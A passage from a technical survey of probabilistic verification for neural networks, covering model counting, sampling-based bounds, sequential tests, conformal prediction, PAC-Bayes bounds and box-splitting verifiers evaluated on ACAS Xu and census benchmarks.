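The algorithm doesn't know in advance how many conditions it needs, so it adds them until the list is short. Any two violations survive independently of each other, so the standard deviation of the number left is at most √31, or 18% of the average. Repeating the procedure and taking the median makes large errors very unlikely.

Baluta and colleagues used this technique in a tool called NPAQ, which translates a binarised network and a property into a logical formula whose auxiliary variables do not change the count. NPAQ's estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count with a chosen confidence. They tested 84 networks, trained on handwritten digits or census records, with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of the 1,056 resulting formulas within the 24-hour limit. This was possible despite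 NP-hardness because modern solvers handle many large formulas well. The running time did not depend on the number of violations, whereas sampling takes longer when violations are rarer.

The counts showed, as a test set could not, that two training methods meant to make networks more robust to attacks left them less robust than ordinary training did. They also showed that in networks with a planted backdoor, where a certain pattern in the input triggers the attacker's chosen answer, the attack's success rate on test images could differ greatly from its rate over all inputs with the pattern.

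NPAQ gives every combination of bits the same weight, and most combinations look like noise, so a rate over all of them, as in the second finding, may have little to do with real images. The results also do not carry over to ordinary networks, because binarising a network generally changes which inputs violate the property.

For ordinary networks, Marzari and colleagues developed a randomised program called CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the input region in two and keeps one part at random, until an exact count is feasible. It then scales the count up to compensate for the discarded parts. The result is correct on average, however unevenly the violations are spread. The result exceeds four times the true value at most a quarter of the time, so dividing it by four gives a lower bound on p with at least 75% confidence. The smallest of ten such bounds holds with 99.9999% confidence.

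A lower bound on p can only show that a network is unsafe. To certify a network, one can bound the probability of safe behaviour from below, but dividing by four would leave a bound of at most 25%, which is too weak. Dividing by 1.01 takes 463 runs for 99% confidence, and even then the method can at best prove that p is just below 1%.

### Within a fixed additive error

If a fixed additive error is acceptable, it is enough to run the network on random inputs and report the share of violations. About 26,500 samples put this estimate within one percentage point of p with 99% confidence. The required sample size is the same for a network with 300 ReLUs and one with 138 million parameters, although each run of the larger network takes longer. The hardness arguments do not apply, because an estimate with an error of one percentage point need not distinguish p = 0 from p = 10⁻²⁵.

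| Question | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is p exactly? | #P-hard | The answer would count the solutions of a formula. |
| Is p above a sharp threshold? | PP-hard | A few such answers would give the exact count. |
| What is p to within a constant factor? | NP-hard, but possible with an NP solver and hashing | The answer would show whether p is zero. |
| What is p to within a fixed additive error? | Randomised polynomial time | Random sampling suffices. |

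### Estimating p without randomness

With sampling, there is always a probability δ that the bound is wrong. A deterministic algorithm with the same accuracy would remove this risk, but nobody knows whether a fast one exists. Theorists study this as the circuit acceptance probability problem, where the task is to estimate the share of inputs on which a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates outputs 1, with an error of at most, for example, one tenth. A network can compute these gates with ReLUs, since for inputs of 0 and 1, "not a" is 1 − a and "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1). A fast deterministic estimator for networks would therefore also work for circuits.

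A fast deterministic estimator would also make randomness unnecessary for every problem in BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. On a given instance, such an algorithm is a circuit whose inputs are coin tosses. The circuit outputs "yes" for at least 2/3 of the possible toss sequences if the correct answer is yes, and for at most 1/3 otherwise. Estimating this share to within one tenth is enough to determine the answer, so the estimator would prove that P = BPP. Most theorists expect this, but proving it is a central open problem of derandomisation, the study of replacing randomised algorithms with deterministic ones.

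Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully derandomised a more restricted class of algorithms, those whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Running a neural network generally takes more memory than that, because the program must store the outputs of a whole layer. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the company's results in theoretical computer science and related fields as of 7 October, contains no proof that P = BPP.

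An older theorem places BPP in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which limits how hard the problem can be. *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) outlines Lautemann's proof. If P equalled NP, the hierarchy would collapse to P, so a fast deterministic estimator would exist. Nobody knows whether P = NP would also make exact counting easy.

### What sampling requires

Sampling is fast only if five conditions hold. The verifier must be able to draw inputs from the right distribution, and checking one input must take little compute. The tolerance must not be exponentially small. Either verdict must be acceptable when the probability is close to the threshold. The verifier must also be allowed to use random numbers.

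Sampling becomes difficult when only inputs that meet some condition count. If the condition is a logical formula, drawing even one suitable input means solving the formula, which is NP-hard. A verifier can discard unsuitable samples, but this is slow if few samples meet the condition. Studying the braking network only in its flawed corner would take 1,000 draws from the whole square for each useful one.

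*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this problem in controllers with memory. The actions of such a controller depend on a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises its past observations. Most combinations of these numbers never occur in operation, so sampling them uniformly mixes real situations with impossible ones. Marzari and Marchesini train a classifier to recognise the states that can occur, so the classifier's errors also affect the result.

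Checking one input usually takes about as much computation as running the network once. But if the sampled property is itself local robustness, as in the method by Blohm and colleagues, every check is an NP-hard problem. The program by Katz and colleagues needed four hours for one input at the larger radius, and at that rate 1,000 samples would take more than five months. One can set a time limit for each check and count undecided inputs as violations. The resulting bound is correct, but it cannot fall far below the share of undecided inputs, which was 6.6% for one of Kaulen's image classifiers. Testing random changes to each input would take little computation but address only probabilistic robustness.

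If the tolerated probability of a violation is exponentially small, the probabilistic question amounts to the strict one. With 100 binary inputs, a single violation has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and finding it would take around 10³⁰ samples. Rare violations can matter at less extreme scales too. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of agents on a grid game and a robot navigation task. The inputs that misled the agents could be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing was unlikely to reach, yet a few of them had a major effect on safety.

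Suppose the tolerance is 2%. With enough samples, a verifier can almost always reject networks with p above 2% and approve those with p below 1%, as long as either verdict is acceptable in between. Without this grey zone, the task becomes the PP-hard threshold question. Halving the width of the zone takes about four times as many samples. Because the zone here lies below the tolerance, a developer whose network falls in it may be denied a certificate, but approving that network would not put an unsafe one into use.

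A black-box verifier can establish very little without random numbers, because for any set of inputs it tries, some network behaves well on those and badly on all others. To be certain that p ≤ 1% for a network with 100 binary inputs, it would have to try 99% of the roughly 10³⁰ input combinations. If it tries 459 random combinations and finds no violation, it can claim the same bound with 99% confidence, provided that nobody has adapted the network to those combinations. A deterministic white-box verifier might do much better, but whether it can always be fast is the open question about circuits.

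### Few inputs and fixed depth

For some networks, even the exact value of p is easy to compute. In a network with two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches between active and inactive along a straight line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. One layer of 300 ReLUs therefore creates at most 45,151 pieces, although 300 ReLUs have about 10⁹⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. The network is linear on each piece, so if the property sets a limit on the output, the part of each piece that violates it is a polygon. If all inputs in the region are equally likely, p is the total area of these polygons divided by the area of the region.

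With d inputs and one layer, the number of pieces grows no faster than nᵈ. Each further layer can divide every piece again. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the total number of pieces is polynomial in n, and so is the time needed to compute their volumes. Polynomial time can still be impractical. For the aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 10³⁸ pieces.

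Computing p exactly is still #P-hard if only the depth or only the number of inputs is fixed. Formulas with many variables translate into networks with just one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even at that depth. It is also hard for deep networks with a single input, because they can extract the input's binary digits one after another and treat them as separate inputs.

### Does the argument against certifying alignment hold?

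Agarwal's argument that no fast verifier can be both sound and complete applies differently to a verifier that may use random numbers. In the example with the threshold θ, the system gives the wrong answer on a share θ of the inputs between 0 and 1, so the violation probability is θ. With a tolerance of 5%, the system with θ = 0.04 is within the tolerance and the system with θ = 0.06 is not, although they differ only on an interval of width 0.02.

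Agarwal's proof fixes the verifier's queries first and then chooses two systems that agree on all of them. This works against a deterministic verifier, because an opponent can predict its queries, but it fails if the verifier draws its queries at random after the systems have been chosen. Each query then misses the interval with probability 0.98, and 500 queries all miss it with probability 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. Without the information that θ is either 0.04 or 0.06, the verifier has to estimate p. About 3,100 random queries are enough to distinguish 4% from 6% with an error probability of at most about 1%.

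In this example, even a deterministic verifier needs only one query, at 0.05. Agarwal also proves that every deterministic verifier with n queries must reject some aligned systems, namely those with θ in an interval of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)). But in the proof, Agarwal chooses the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the queries, whereas a verifier would normally be given the standard in advance.

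Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. This is true for black-box verifiers, but in that case a white-box verifier could be sound and complete for strict properties of ReLU networks and still run in polynomial time.

Agarwal's experiment does not support the general claim either. It uses a network with two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLUs, which should output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval arithmetic without splitting proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but not for those covering 64% or more. The 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact check of the whole square would be easy. The experiment therefore shows a limit of interval arithmetic, not of fast verification in general. The property may also be false on the full square, since the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points.

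A narrower version of the argument holds. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time verifier is sound and complete for strict properties of all ReLU networks. A verifier that only samples inputs cannot decide cases arbitrarily close to a sharp threshold or rule out a violation on one input in 10³⁰, which matters if an attacker can search for that input. Agarwal accepts that random tests can limit the probability of certifying a misaligned system, but counts this as giving up soundness. Agarwal also objects that such tests measure a substitute for alignment, such as a benchmark score, and that drawing more samples does not make the substitute a better measure of alignment.

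## Bounds from random samples

A sampling verifier draws n independent inputs from the stated distribution, runs the network on each and counts the violations. The bound it can certify depends on n, the count, and whether anyone looked at the results before choosing the claim or deciding when to stop sampling.

### No observed violations

Suppose p is larger than the tolerance ε. A random input then satisfies the property with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − ε, so the probability that n independent inputs all satisfy it is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. A verifier that certifies "p ≤ ε" only after n clean samples therefore approves such a network with probability at most δ, provided that

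(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so this takes about n = ln(1/δ)/ε samples. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, so about 13,800 clean samples are enough.

High confidence requires few extra samples. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of samples, but dividing ε by a thousand multiplies that number by a thousand. Even with δ = 0.05, the verifier needs about 3 billion clean samples for ε = 10⁻⁹. The large image classifiers in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* took 0.003 seconds per sample, so 3 billion samples would take 104 days. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues needed two hours for 381 runs of an aircraft simulator, and at that speed 3 billion runs would take 1,800 years.

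The formula does not include the number of possible inputs or the size of the network. Each run is like tossing a coin that shows "violation" with probability p, so the distribution of the number of violations in n runs depends only on n and p. The 13,800 sampled photographs are a negligible fraction of all possible photographs. They put an upper bound on the total probability of the violating inputs but do not show where those inputs are.

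A network passes such a test reliably only if its p is far below the tolerance. For a 90% chance of drawing 13,800 samples without a violation, p must be at most 0.00076%, about 130 times lower than the tolerance of 0.1%. A single violation in the sample is therefore no evidence that p exceeds ε.

### A lower limit for black-box methods

The same formula limits what any black-box method can achieve, even one that chooses its test inputs cleverly. We can divide the input space into a very large number of equally probable cells and build a network that violates the property in each cell with probability slightly above ε, independently of the other cells. Its p is then almost certainly above ε.

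Each new cell the method checks has no violation with probability about 1 − ε, however the method chooses it. With probability about (1 − ε)ⁿ, all n queries find no violation, and the method has the same evidence as for a flawless network. If it certifies flawless networks, it also certifies this faulty one with that probability. Keeping the probability below δ requires at least about ln(1/δ)/ε queries.

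Therefore, no choice of test inputs can certify p ≤ 10⁻⁹ for an arbitrary network in far fewer than 3 billion runs. A method that takes far fewer runs must use the network's weights or assume something about where violations lie, as rare-event methods do.

### Bounds when some samples fail

If k of the n samples violate the property, the natural estimate of p is k/n. Hoeffding's inequality turns it into a bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

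p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin on the right is the same for every k, which is wasteful when violations are rare. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of the count instead. It is the largest p for which a count of k or fewer still has probability at least δ. For k = 0 this gives the zero-violation bound. With 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, the upper bounds compare as follows:

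| Violations | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.20% |
| 5,000 | 51.5% | 51.2% |

Clopper–Pearson is better for yes-or-no outcomes, especially if p is small. Hoeffding's inequality also covers averages of scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of an image that a network labels wrongly. It also gives a sample size that is large enough whatever the result.

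Allowing a few violations makes a test less likely to reject good networks. To certify p ≤ 0.1% with δ = 10⁻⁶ while accepting up to ten violations, a verifier needs about 34,400 samples, two and a half times as many as a test that allows none. A network then passes nine times out of ten if its p is about a fifth of the tolerance.

### Stopping early and testing many properties

These bounds assume that the tester fixed n in advance. Suppose the tolerance and δ are both 1%, so that 459 samples without a violation suffice. A tester who finds one violation in 459 samples might continue to 662, where Clopper–Pearson would allow one. Each test alone wrongly approves a network with p just above 1% at most 1% of the time, but the tester now has two chances to approve the network, which raises the probability of a wrong approval to 1.6%. Someone who recomputes the interval after every sample and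 keeps sampling indefinitely will, with probability 1, eventually see an interval that excludes the true p.

Testing several properties on the same samples causes a similar problem. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, gives the example of a tester who certifies that a system's pressure rarely exceeds 5 and then reuses the data for a limit of 6. If each bound is wrong with probability δ, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2δ, or mδ for m properties.

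The usual remedy is to give each property a confidence of 1 − δ/m. The number of samples n then grows only with the logarithm of m. For 1,000 properties with ε = 0.001 and an overall δ of 10⁻⁶, a verifier needs 20,700 clean samples instead of 13,800. But the list of properties must be complete before sampling starts. If a developer retrains the network to remove the observed violations and then repeats the test on the same inputs, the second test gives no guarantee, because the network now depends on the sample.

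### Sequential tests

A sequential test may stop early because it divides δ in advance among its possible stopping points. PROVERO, the tool in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, takes a threshold t and a width η. With confidence 1 − δ, it answers "yes" if p is at most t and "no" if p is above t + η. If p is between t and t + η, either answer is acceptable.

PROVERO starts with coarse comparisons, which take few samples. To prove that p is below t, it first compares p = 0 with p > t, then p ≤ t/2 with p > t, and so on. It alternates these with comparisons above t + η, halving the gap each time. It compares t with t + η, which takes many samples, only if all the other comparisons fail. Suppose t is 10%, η is 0.1%, δ is 1% and the true p is 30%. PROVERO returns "no" after 4,246 samples, whereas a fixed-size test that can separate 10% from 10.1% would take about two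 million.

The paper tested PROVERO on 38 image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units, checking whether a random pixel change within a given radius left the class unchanged. PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases, within 10 minutes per image for handwritten digits and 33 minutes for ImageNet photographs. ERAN, a verifier for strict guarantees, ran out of time on all five ImageNet networks, but it had the harder task of ruling out every harmful change.

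The paper reports that PROVERO needed 27 to 687 times fewer samples than direct estimation. The largest saving is misleading because the baseline used 55 million samples, far more than necessary. In that experiment, t was 0.01%, η was 0.1% and δ was 1%, and PROVERO took about 80,000 samples on average. A test with a fixed sample size of about 10,600 could give the same guarantee by answering "yes" if at most four samples were violations. Sequential testing saves samples when p is far from the threshold and η is small compared with t, but here η was ten times t.

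A "yes" generally rules out only values of p above t + η. One experiment in the paper examined a classifier that adds random noise to its computation and certifies a radius for each image. At five times that radius, the paper reports with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of changes alter the class. But t and η were both 1%, so the guaranteed limit is 2%.

The paper also measured, for each image, the largest radius at which PROVERO still answered "yes" for t = 0.1%. This radius had an average correlation of about 0.85 with the smallest change that two standard attacks needed to succeed. The radius can therefore help to compare networks, but it does not guarantee that an attack within it will fail.

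### One sample for infinitely many claims

Dividing δ by the number of properties fails if there are infinitely many. For example, a developer may want to state a radius within which a classifier's predictions are stable for every level of the classifier's certainty. Blohm and colleagues certify all such statements with one sample.

For each sampled input, the method records the score that the classifier assigns to its chosen class and the input's robust radius, which is the distance to the nearest input with a different class. A subroutine called a robustness oracle supplies this radius. Each claim has the form "predictions with a score of at least s are robust within radius r", so a counterexample is an input with a score of at least s and a robust radius below r. If each input is plotted with its radius on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis, the counterexamples to a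 claim are the points in the quarter of the plane to the upper left of (r, s).

An ε-net is a set of points with at least one point in every such quarter-plane whose probability is at least ε. If the sample is an ε-net and contains no counterexample to a claim, the claim's counterexamples have a total probability below ε. This holds for all claims at once, so the developer may choose r and s after seeing the data.

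The number of samples needed to obtain an ε-net depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the regions. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every subset. For these quarter-planes it is 2. Among three points, a region that contains both the one with the largest radius and the one with the lowest score also contains the third. With VC dimension d, a random sample of size n is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

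n ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nε/8))).

This formula also doesn't include the number of pixels or weights. Blohm and colleagues split δ equally between the ε-net and a check that high scores are common enough for the claim to be meaningful. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, they needed 989,534 inputs, about 21 times as many as for a single claim. They considered only scores that at least 1% of predictions reach, so among the predictions that reach such a score, fewer than 0.0001/0.01 = 1% can be less robust than stated.

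The meaning of the result depends on the oracle. For networks trained on handwritten digits, one oracle was auto_LiRPA, which uses linear bound propagation to find a radius that is certainly safe. Because auto_LiRPA is slow, the experiments with it used a larger ε, 0.0025, and 31,635 inputs, which took about four hours for a network with 1.7 million parameters. For the largest network, with 9.5 million parameters, the oracle was PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a different class. PGD finds violations but cannot prove that there are none, so with this oracle the guarantee only limits how often PGD succeeds within the stated radius.

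They compared the guarantees with results on 10,000 test images in 230 runs on 40 networks, and the two were consistent in 211 runs. Most of the 19 exceptions came from a few splits of the data, a pattern they attribute to imperfect sampling. They did not have a million independent images, so they added random noise to the roughly 10,000 they had set aside. The theorem therefore applies to noisy copies of those images, and the test results are the only evidence that the guarantees also hold for new images.

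Blohm's thesis explains why such broad claims still need only a practical number of samples. The number needed to show that a probability is below ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, whereas the number needed to measure it to within ε is proportional to 1/ε². The size of an ε-net includes an additional factor for the complexity of the claims, but for small ε it is still much smaller than the sample needed to estimate a single probability to within ε.

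### Fitting a claim to the samples

Scenario optimisation uses the samples to choose the claim that is certified. A verifier might draw the smallest disc that contains all sampled outputs and certify that future outputs will rarely fall outside it. The disc has three adjustable numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius. At most three samples determine it, and removing any of the others would not change it. Those other samples therefore serve as a test of the disc, and all of them fall inside it. The verifier must allow for every possible choice of the three samples, but this only moderately increases the number of samples required.

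The same reasoning works for any convex optimisation problem, which is one where every local optimum is a global optimum and mixtures of allowed solutions are allowed. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, use the condition

n ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + d),

where d is the number of adjustable quantities. In their example, a neural network controls a system of ten connected parts, and each connection fails with probability 20%. They wanted two of the system's final values to lie in a safe region. With d = 3, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they needed 581 simulations.

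The disc chosen to stay as far as possible from the unsafe region, rather than to be as small as possible, lay entirely on the safe side. With a strong emphasis on small size, the disc crossed the boundary and the certificate failed, although the controller was the same. The disc is unnecessary if the goal is only to certify that the outputs are safe. By the zero-violation bound, 225 simulations with no unsafe outputs would certify the same ε and δ. The additional simulations are needed to describe where the outputs are likely to be.

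SAVER, the toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, enlarges or shrinks a given set by a distance that is its only adjustable quantity. It measures how far each sampled output lies outside the set, counting distances inside as negative, and moves the boundary outward by the largest value, or inward if that value is negative. To find a disc that should contain 99.9% of a small network's outputs with 99.9% confidence, their formula required 12,510 samples. The zero-violation bound shows that 6,905 would have been enough, since there is only one adjustable quantity.

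SAVER also offers a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of an entire distribution curve and so covers every disc size at once. With an error of 0.1 percentage points, the method needed 3,800,452 samples. It shrank the disc's radius from 20,000 to 767, while the scenario method reduced it only to 16,221. The network's inputs occasionally took extreme values, and one extreme output is enough to keep the scenario disc large. But the smaller disc contained 99.9% of the sampled outputs, so the guarantee is only 99.8% after subtracting the possible error.

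In another example, an aircraft steers along a runway using noisy camera images. It was meant to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres, with 90% probability, but the samples did not support this target. The scenario method, which needed 126 simulations, widened the limit to 2.25 metres. The other method gave a limit of 1.9 metres from 381 simulations, but it guarantees only 80% probability because its estimate can be off by ten percentage points.

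### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from samples, but usually gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a network in a car estimates the distance to an obstacle. The engineers collect 99 new situations in which they know the true distance, and sort the network's errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the car reports each future estimate as a range of plus or minus 1.2 metres. When the next error is ranked together with these 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest and therefore within 1.2 metres. This holds for any network and any distribution, as long as the collected and future situations come from the same distribution.

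This guarantee is marginal, so it does not hold for each input separately. If 90% of driving is in daylight, the range could contain the true distance 99.5% of the time by day and only 54.5% of the time at night. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives an example from drug discovery, where a method can have the guaranteed average success rate and still understate the uncertainty for some candidate drugs.

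A larger calibration sample does not remove this problem. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution. This is because, much as with black-box methods, the true distances could behave quite differently in a tiny region around one input, and the sample would probably contain nothing from that region. For numerical predictions, *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that no finite range can satisfy such a guarantee.

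Engineers can still ask for a guarantee for each of several groups, which *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls perhaps the simplest compromise. For example, they could calibrate separately on 99 night-time situations. The guarantee would then cover night driving on average, but not wet roads at night in particular. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software that measures how unevenly a method's errors fall across inputs.

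All bounds on p over random inputs have this limitation, whatever their confidence, as the braking network's flawed corner illustrates.

### Bounds from training data

Every method so far needs samples that played no part in training. A network can memorise its training examples, so its error on them may be far below its error on new ones. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this, so they can use the training data as evidence. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a network with random weights and compare the distribution of weights after training with one chosen before anyone saw the data. The further training has moved the distribution, the larger the penalty the bound adds to the training error.

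This penalty makes the bounds weak. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) reports a network that misclassified 16.3% of test images of handwritten digits. The PAC-Bayes bound on its error was 33.5%. At the same 97.5% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound from 10,000 test images would be about 17%. On CIFAR-10, the paper's best bound was 73.8%, while random guessing has an error of 90%.

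A held-out test evaluates one finished network, but a PAC-Bayes bound must hold for every distribution of weights that training might have produced. The bound therefore includes a penalty that grows with the number of weights, even if many of them have little effect on the output. Choosing the initial distribution with part of the training data makes the bound much tighter. But García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, this amounts to a more complicated way of running an ordinary held-out test.

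## Sound bounds on a violation probability from analysing the network

A verifier that uses a network's weights can bound p with certainty. It divides the input space into boxes, proves that the network is safe or unsafe throughout as many of them as possible, and adds up their probabilities. Computing time grows quickly with the number of inputs, so some methods use random samples for part of the work, and their bounds are no longer certain.

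### Adding up boxes

The algorithm by Boetius and colleagues works like strict branch and bound, except that it measures how much of the input space violates the property instead of stopping at the first violation. It keeps a list of undecided boxes, which at first contains only the whole input space, and starts from the trivial bounds 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because deciding them would tighten the bounds most.
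2. Compute a range for the output over each selected box with CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation.
3. If the property holds on a whole box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound on p. If it fails on a whole box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. Remove both kinds of box from the list.
4. Split each remaining selected box in two along one input and put the halves back on the list.

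To choose the input for step 4, the algorithm tries each one and uses interval arithmetic, which is faster than CROWN, to predict which split will help most.

The braking network's flaw covers distances from 19.5 to 20 metres and speeds from 10 to 10.2 metres per second, so p is 0.1% for uniform inputs. Suppose the verifier can decide every box that does not straddle the flaw's edge, and starts by halving distance and speed in turn. The first split, at 15 metres, leaves a safe half and an undecided half. After eight splits, the only undecided box covers distances from 19.375 to 20 and speeds from 10 to 10.625, which is 1/256 of the square. One more split by distance and four by speed produce the first box entirely inside the flaw.

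| Splits | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0–100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0–50% |
| 8 | 99.61% | 0% | 0.39% | 0–0.39% |
| 13 | 99.80% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.05–0.20% |

The bounds are correct at every stage, so the user can stop at any time. Some boxes always straddle the edge, but their total probability shrinks towards zero. The algorithm therefore eventually reaches a verdict, unless p equals the tolerance exactly or the output equals its limit exactly over a region with positive probability. The completeness proof covers a variant of the splitting rule that Boetius and colleagues used in their experiments, not the rule itself. The variant regularly splits the longest side and performs about as well.

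The method needs an exact formula for the probability of a box. For independent inputs, this is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range. Correlated Gaussian inputs are linear functions of independent ones, so the verifier can add these functions to the network as an extra first layer. The best strict verifiers split the states of ReLUs instead of the inputs, but the resulting pieces are not boxes, and computing their probabilities takes a lot of computation. *BaB-prob* does split ReLUs, but its verdicts hold only with a stated confidence. BEAVER, a verifier for language models, keeps a similar tally of probability over the texts that a model might write.

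Bounds on several probabilities can also settle a fairness question, such as whether the acceptance rate for disadvantaged job applicants is at least 0.8 times the rate for advantaged ones. Suppose half of all applicants are disadvantaged, and the verifier has shown that 20–22% of all applicants are disadvantaged and accepted, while 23–26% are advantaged and accepted. The ratio of the two acceptance rates then lies between 20/26 ≈ 0.77 and 22/23 ≈ 0.96, so it could be above or below 0.8. If further splitting narrows the shares to 20.5–21.5% and 24–25%, the ratio is at least 20.5/25 = 0.82, and the network meets the fairness requirement.

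Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors when they add up the probabilities, so the bounds are certain only in exact arithmetic.

### Collision avoidance

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of the 45 small networks that Katz and colleagues verified in *Reluplex*. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible recommendations, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. The system follows the recommendation with the lowest score. Property φ2 requires that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" does not receive the highest score, which would rank it as the worst option.

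Boetius and colleagues bounded how often three of the networks violate φ2 when all inputs in the region are equally likely. They compared their bounds with exact rates computed by ProVe_SLR, an older branch-and-bound tool. They also ran ε-ProVe, a partly statistical tool introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023).

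| Network | Exact rate (time) | Sound bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | ε-ProVe, upper bound at 99.9% confidence (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 3.61% (65 s) |
| N4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.73% (20 s) |
| N5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 4.52% (57 s) |

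For N4,3 and N5,8, the sound upper bound after 10 seconds was lower than the bound ε-ProVe produced in about a minute. This happened in 13 of the 36 cases Boetius and colleagues examined. They used a desktop computer without a graphics processor, whereas the exact rates were computed on stronger hardware.

With 100,000 random inputs, plain sampling would estimate the violation probability of N4,3 to within about ±0.12 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, giving a range of roughly 1.31% to 1.55%. That range is less than half as wide as the sound bounds after an hour. Sampling would also take less than a second, since Marzari and colleagues ran another ACAS Xu network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds. Even at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹², the margin would be about ±0.27 points, and the range would still be slightly narrower than the sound bounds.

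An error probability of 10⁻¹² is negligible next to the risk of a programming mistake, so removing it is a weak reason to spend an hour. The boxes themselves are more useful. Every input in a safe box is guaranteed to be safe, even if an attacker chooses it. The unsafe boxes show where the network fails, so developers can retrain it there or hand those situations to a backup system. If the assumed distribution is wrong, they can add up the same boxes with new probabilities without analysing the network again. They can also check the bounds repeatedly, or retrain the network and repeat the analysis, without the corrections that repeated sampling requires.

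Boetius and colleagues also compared their algorithm with SpaceScanner, a tool that divides the input space into many-sided pieces instead of boxes. The task was to bound the probability of each recommendation of one ACAS Xu network when two of its inputs vary by up to 5% of their range. Their algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with a published average of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner on better hardware.

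### The number of inputs

The undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which has d − 1 dimensions when there are d inputs. If all boxes have sides of length h, the number that touch the boundary grows like 1/hᵈ⁻¹ as h shrinks, while their total volume shrinks only in proportion to h. Halving the undecided probability therefore takes about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes: twice as many for two inputs, 16 times for five and 128 times for eight.

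The results for N4,3 roughly fit this rule. Between one minute and one hour, the gap between the bounds shrank by a factor of 2.6. With five inputs, the rule predicts that shrinking the gap this much takes 2.6⁴, or about 47, times as many boxes, and the computing time rose by a factor of 60. The gap for N4,9 shrank faster, by a factor of about seven.

Earlier tests of sound methods often used tiny networks. The benchmark for FairSquare, a fairness verifier from 2017, has networks with two or three inputs and at most two hidden units. On the problems that both tools solved, the median time was 44 seconds for FairSquare and 4 seconds for the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues.

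To find the limits of their algorithm, Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census data. Its networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the verifier must decide whether these networks satisfy demographic parity between the sexes. The benchmark has eight versions, which use one to eight inputs, such as age, education and weekly working hours. The algorithm solved the first seven in under 30 minutes each but did not finish the eighth within an hour.

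All inputs in this benchmark are discrete, so a computer could also try every combination. That was faster for up to three inputs. With four inputs there are 38,000 combinations, and with eight there are 2.4 billion.

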